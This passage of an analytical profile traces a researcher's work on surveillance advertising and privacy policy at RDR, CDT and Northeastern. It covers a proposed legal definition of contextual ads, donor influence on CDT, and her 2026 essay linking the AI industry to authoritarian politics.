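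Lane also made the most direct challenge to her main argument. He said advertisers pay huge sums to reach the Super Bowl's large audience without targeting anyone. He thought ending targeted advertising would do less good than dealing with the algorithms that keep people on a platform. Her RDR reports had left the same gap in the business-model argument.

In a later essay for RDR, she answered that ending constant data collection would weaken the recommendation algorithms that help harmful posts spread. That depends on how a law defines the service. A platform could say that choosing posts for each user is the service, and that it therefore needs to record every click and pause. If a law allowed this, it would end much of the tracking across other websites but leave the engagement-driven feed almost unchanged.

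### From consent to a ban

Representative Debbie Dingell asked Maréchal what evidence there was that the bills' changes to algorithms would affect how much people use platforms, and at what cost. Maréchal offered no evidence on either point, but said that the most effective step would be to ban "surveillance advertising", which relies on tracking people, preferably through a comprehensive privacy law. Her written statement did not ask for a ban on targeted advertising.

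Earlier in the hearing, she had said that Congress needed to understand platforms in much more detail to legislate well. The case for a ban, like the business-model argument, is stronger on privacy and discrimination than on disinformation.

By 2022, Maréchal's first demand was a ban on surveillance advertising. In *We can't govern the internet without governing online advertising*, her essay for RDR, she argues that governments should prohibit it and push companies towards contextual ads, which match the page instead of the person, such as an ad for pans on a cooking video. If a full ban is politically impossible, she argues, governments should regulate data collection and targeting, though she warns that complicated rules would be harder and more expensive to enforce. Europe's experience with consent supports this warning. Maréchal had told the House that even she often clicked "accept"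 on consent pop-ups because refusing took half a dozen more clicks.

With or without a ban, she wanted companies to do the following:

- publish their rules for ads and data on how they enforce them
- moderate ads effectively in every language in which they sell them
- assess the effect of their ad policies on human rights and let independent researchers check their claims
- let advertisers appeal when the company wrongly rejects an ad

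The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle. Maréchal replies that American law protects speech but not the right to pay a company to distribute it, and she cites past limits on tobacco advertising. Her claim is too strong, because in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court protected a political message that its sponsors had paid the newspaper to print. Tobacco ads are commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, so limits on them are a poor guide to what Congress may do about campaign ads.

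Her position was stronger in 2020, when she and her co-authors chose privacy law partly because it avoids most disputes over speech. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) also saw privacy and consumer protection law as ways to avoid First Amendment problems. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. A privacy law that singled out advertisers could face the same objection, while one that limited data collection for everyone would be easier to defend.

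The economic objection is that small businesses use targeted ads to find customers, and that news sites and free services depend on the revenue. Maréchal accepts that online ads are essential to small businesses and digital journalism, and she asks governments to consider both before making platforms liable for ads. Companies claim that users like relevant ads. In 2020, she and her co-authors replied that, if so, many users would opt in.

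Some evidence suggests that publishers would lose little. At the House hearing, Representative Kelly Armstrong, a Republican, cited a 2019 study which found that publishers earned only about 4 per cent more per ad, or $0.00008, when they had a user's tracking cookie. But the figure covers only publishers' earnings. A small shop that relies on Facebook to find buyers for an unusual product could lose much more, and Maréchal gives no estimate of that loss.

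In the essay, she also expected a ban to improve unpaid content, which was too hopeful. She predicted that sites publishing disinformation for profit would collapse, but they could run contextual ads like other sites. She also predicted that companies would build AI tools to moderate ads in many languages and then use them on ordinary posts, but a few months earlier she had told the House that only human judgment could do that kind of moderation.

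### What became of the proposals

RDR put these demands to Congress and the FTC in 2022. It endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill for a national privacy law, citing its own 2022 Big Tech Scorecard, in which none of the 14 companies scored above 60 per cent and privacy was the weakest of the three categories. The bill would have barred targeted ads to minors and let adults opt out of them. RDR supported the bill even though it fell short of the ban Maréchal wanted. The bill passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House.

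On 21 November 2022, RDR sent comments to the FTC, which was considering rules on commercial surveillance and data security. Rich had warned the House a year earlier that the FTC would struggle to do this alone. For each requirement in a rule, the FTC must prove that the practice is both widespread and either unfair or deceptive, and some rules had taken years. She was right, as the FTC had not even published a proposed rule when Lina Khan left as chair in January 2025.

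Congress passed none of the seven bills from the 2021 hearing before its term ended in January 2023. In her 2022 essay, Maréchal noted that online political ads were still unregulated despite repeated attempts to bring the Honest Ads Act to a vote. In September 2020, the SEC made it harder for small shareholders to file resolutions by adopting a rule change that she and her co-authors had asked it to drop.

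The European Union did much more of what she wanted. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, bans platforms from targeting ads at minors through profiling and from using sensitive data such as religion or health to target anyone. The largest platforms must also keep a public database of all their ads, assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights and give approved researchers access to data.

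## What did the job at CDT involve, and what followed it?

Maréchal moved from RDR to CDT in 2022, probably in the second half of the year. CDT's annual report for 2022, *A Path Forward for Democracy*, lists her among that year's new staff but doesn't give a month. Her RDR author page still lists her as policy director and links her to the comments RDR sent the FTC on 21 November. RDR may have posted those after she left, so they don't show when she moved.

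At CDT she ran the Privacy and Data Project with Eric Null, a lawyer who had come from the digital rights group Access Now in January 2022. Null started as director, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. *Eric Null*, a biography from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives his title as "co-director" in the text and "director" in the heading. He led CDT's work on comprehensive privacy laws and agency privacy rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Eric Null*. Maréchal had campaigned for a comprehensive privacy law at RDR, but at CDT that work was mainly Null's.

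The Knight First Amendment Institute's biography lists her own areas as AI policy, online advertising, disability rights, workers' rights, and virtual and augmented reality. She managed projects on privacy and data protection in each. Some of this work had begun before she arrived. Early in 2022, Null told the IAPP that CDT was watching employee-monitoring software for bias against disabled people. For instance, a program might allow a fixed time for a toilet break, but a wheelchair user might need longer. The business-model argument is little help here, because the employer wants the data to manage staff, not to sell ads.

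In 2022, CDT pressed the White House and federal agencies for guidance on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants and tenants. The annual report credits this work to CDT as a whole, so it doesn't show what Maréchal contributed.

### Defining a contextual ad

In October 2023, CDT launched a working group on online advertising. The unsigned opening slides, CDT's *The Future of Online Advertising* (2023), argue that the market fails most of the people in it because advertisers lose money to fraudulent sites and unwillingly fund extremists, publishers lose revenue, and users put up with surveillance.

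The following August, Maréchal and Nick Doty, a senior technologist at CDT, published a policy brief from this project. *Defining Contextual Advertising* (Maréchal and Doty, 2024) sets out a definition precise enough to write into law. In her 2022 essay for RDR, Maréchal had wanted governments to push companies towards contextual ads. A law that did this would have to define which ads count, and some companies were already selling "contextual" products that also used data about people's past behaviour.

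Under the definition, advertisers may choose a contextual ad based only on what a person is viewing or searching for at that moment, not on who the person is. Maréchal and Doty allow a few exceptions, including rough location and language.

| Type of information | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and apps | The page or app in use | Browsing history, other apps on the phone |
| Video and audio | The current programme, and the item just before or after the ad | Earlier viewing history |
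| Search | The current query and its results | Past searches |
| Social media | The subject of a group or of the post beside the ad | Age, gender and other profile details |
| Device | Details needed to display the ad | Unique device numbers, or guesses about the owner based on the device |

The experts Maréchal and Doty consulted disagreed about how precisely ads should be allowed to target people by location. Industry representatives generally accepted the rule in several US states, which treats a location as precise if it places someone within a radius of 1,850 feet, or an area of about one square kilometre. Some civil society groups wanted a minimum of 10 square miles, about 26 times as large. Maréchal and Doty made the larger area their general minimum but allowed areas down to about one square kilometre if at least 5,000 people are online there, as in parts of Manhattan or Paris.

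This compromise protects people better in cities than in the countryside because the 10-square-mile rule has no minimum population. At Wyoming's average density of about six people per square mile, 10 square miles would hold only about 60 people, so an advertiser could single out one small settlement.

The definition has a bigger gap on social media. Maréchal and Doty allow an ad next to a post on the same subject, but platforms choose the posts in a feed by profiling the user. Suppose a platform infers that a woman is pregnant and shows her a post about prams. A pram company could advertise beside that post without using any personal data itself, and the ad would seem to meet the definition even though she saw it because of profiling. Maréchal and Doty call social media the hardest setting for a definition, and excluding profile details does not solve this problem.

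The definition also covers only how advertisers choose ads. Companies collect personal data for other reasons, such as detecting fraud and measuring whether an ad worked. Maréchal and Doty leave detailed limits on these uses for later, though they say companies should stop using individuals' data wherever reasonable aggregate methods exist. Until someone sets those limits, a site could switch to contextual ads and keep tracking its readers.

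The brief is much milder than her work at RDR, where she had asked Congress to ban what she called surveillance advertising. She and Doty use the more neutral term "behaviorally targeted advertising", leave each jurisdiction to decide what to restrict, and do not attempt a full account of the harms and benefits. They would use industry self-regulation and technical standards, rather than law, to keep alcohol ads off a website about sobriety.

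Much of the substance is the same, though. Data collected to place a contextual ad may not serve any other purpose. People can volunteer information about themselves to get more relevant ads, much as they could opt in under her 2020 proposal. But Maréchal and Doty classify this separately as "self-directed advertising". The brief would also help anyone drafting the ban she had wanted.

### Company access and company money

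RDR published companies' scores and relied on embarrassment to change their behavior. CDT works on legislation, files court briefs and talks to companies directly, which it describes as a way to "understand real-world complexities and support better practices". Its working groups meet in private so that members can share ideas without taking a public position. Companies may be franker in such meetings, and more willing to follow rules they helped to write. But outsiders can't check what a company asked for at CDT the way they can look up its score in the RDR Index. In the 2024 brief, Maréchal and Doty report what "industry" and "civil society" wanted without naming the companies or groups.

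Some of those companies may also have been donors to CDT. Its income in 2022 was $9.1 million, of which 46 per cent came from foundations, 29 per cent from corporations and 12 per cent from Tech Prom, its annual fundraising gala. Amazon and Google each gave at least $500,000, and Apple, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok each gave at least $100,000. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the online ad industry's trade body, gave at least $10,000. Several of these donors had a direct interest in how CDT defined a contextual ad.

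CDT calls itself nonpartisan, publishes its donors' names, and points to clean audits and high ratings from groups that monitor charities. These are good reasons to trust its financial accounts, but auditors do not check whether donors influence policy. The milder objection to Tor's government grants also applies to CDT's donors, who can affect which subjects get attention without dictating conclusions. The brief is evidence against donors dictating conclusions, since its definition leaves out the browsing histories and profiles that Google and Meta use to sell ads.

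CDT took a donor's side on at least one large question. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, it told the Supreme Court that recommending content is inseparable from publishing it, so Section 230 should protect both. This fits poorly with Maréchal's work at RDR, where she treated a platform's choice of what to recommend as separate from the user's speech. She did not necessarily share CDT's view. She had also opposed relying on Section 230 reform, but for a different reason.

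New America, the think tank that formerly hosted RDR, took money from some of the same companies. Its *What Do State Privacy Laws Mean for the Ad Tech Industry* discloses that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google fund work there. That does not mean any of the money reached RDR, which ranked Amazon last among the platforms in 2020.

### The move to Northeastern

Maréchal left CDT sometime between August 2024, when the brief named her as co-director, and May 2026, when Hendrix (2026) introduced her in *Countering Authoritarianism and the Rise of AI Dictatorships* by her title at Northeastern's Institute for Information, the Internet and Democracy.

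The institute studies how technology affects democracy and looks for ways to make it serve democratic institutions better, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for Information, the Internet, and Democracy (IIID)*. John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology, co-founded it, according to Burnes Center for Social Change's *John Wihbey*. Its co-director David Lazer also leads the National Internet Observatory, a $16 million project supported by the US National Science Foundation that collects data for research on internet platforms. In 2021, Maréchal asked Congress to give independent researchers access to this kind of data.

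Maréchal has been on the board of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' freedom to study technology companies, since at least her time at CDT. Lazer was a founding board member, according to the Shorenstein Center's *David Lazer*. Tech Policy Press also lists Maréchal on the advisory council of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group.

The institute's events also overlap with her interests. IIID's *Reclaiming the Internet* announces a 10 November 2026 talk by law professor Olivier Sylvain, who wants lawmakers to look at how companies design their products and to stop deferring to claims about innovation and free speech.

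### The 2026 essay on AI and democracy

In *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, an essay published on 4 May 2026, Maréchal (2026) argues that experts can no longer judge a policy proposal without considering who holds power. She accuses President Trump and Silicon Valley of a joint assault on American democracy. Carrying on as usual, she writes, is "appeasement at best, and fascist collaboration at worst". According to her biography, these opinions are her own, not Northeastern's.

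Her first example is online age checks. Websites can check ages by collecting official ID or analysing faces, and a careful system would pass on only whether someone is over 18. Without a law requiring this, she expects many companies to choose the cheapest option. Data brokers could then get the records and sell them to government agencies, which would otherwise need a subpoena. She would be willing to debate age checks if the government protected people's rights, but she thinks the current one would use the data to persecute its opponents. Here she applies her dissertation's argument about companies and surveillance to the United States.

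Her second example is "AI for Good", the label for projects that use AI for public benefit. She agrees with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI tools are normal technologies, but she thinks the industry behind them is far from normal. She lists executives and investors, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who she says enthusiastically support Trump's authoritarian project. She considers Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an imperfect exception because he refused "killer robots or domestic mass surveillance". She accepts that AI can serve the public interest but expects an industry with these loyalties to build mostly products that serve authoritarian ends.

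Maréchal's author biography refers to "the age of technofascism", a term she does not define there or use in the essay. From her argument, it seems to mean an alliance in which technology billionaires give an authoritarian government money, data and tools in return for protection from regulation.

Her best evidence for such an alliance comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the people she criticises. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, he blamed his own move to the right on protests by tech workers, the SEC's crackdown on cryptocurrency and the Biden administration's attempts to regulate AI. That supports her claim that regulation drove some of these men towards Trump, though one investor's reasons can't be assumed to hold for the whole industry.

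The essay also changes how she connects advertising to the decline of democracy. At RDR, she argued that platforms harmed democracy by spreading falsehoods and dividing the public. In 2026, she argues that their owners became billionaires because governments failed to regulate commercial surveillance, break up monopolies or tax the rich properly, and that they then used the money to gain political power. The new argument avoids the earlier one's weak point, which was that it depended on showing that ads or posts change people's votes. It fits Zuckerberg well, since nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, but much less so Musk, whose fortune comes mainly from cars and rockets.

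She is less convincing about the industry's aims. She writes that the "central political project" behind AI is to eliminate the need for labour, so that owners no longer have an economic reason to respect workers' rights. She reasonably doubts that people who are cutting the safety net would then pay everyone a basic income, but she gives little evidence that the industry shares a single political aim. She also dismisses much of the talk about AI as hype, but the threat to workers is serious only if AI can do much of their work.

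Maréchal attributes part of the industry's politics to "TESCREAL", an acronym that Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres coined for a group of overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. She says their followers want an infallible machine to make humanity's decisions. This poorly describes the effective altruists who work on AI safety, many of whom fear such a machine. She herself writes that they were backing rival sides in the 2026 primaries from the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. A shared ideology cannot easily explain why the accelerationists want less regulation while these effective altruists are campaigning for more.

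The essay mentions advertising profits only briefly, as one reason companies want weaker privacy and competition laws, and does not discuss advertising in chatbots. In the same week's newsletter, Hendrix noted a lawsuit, which the plaintiff had just dropped, accusing Perplexity, Meta and Google of sharing people's chatbot conversations for targeted advertising.
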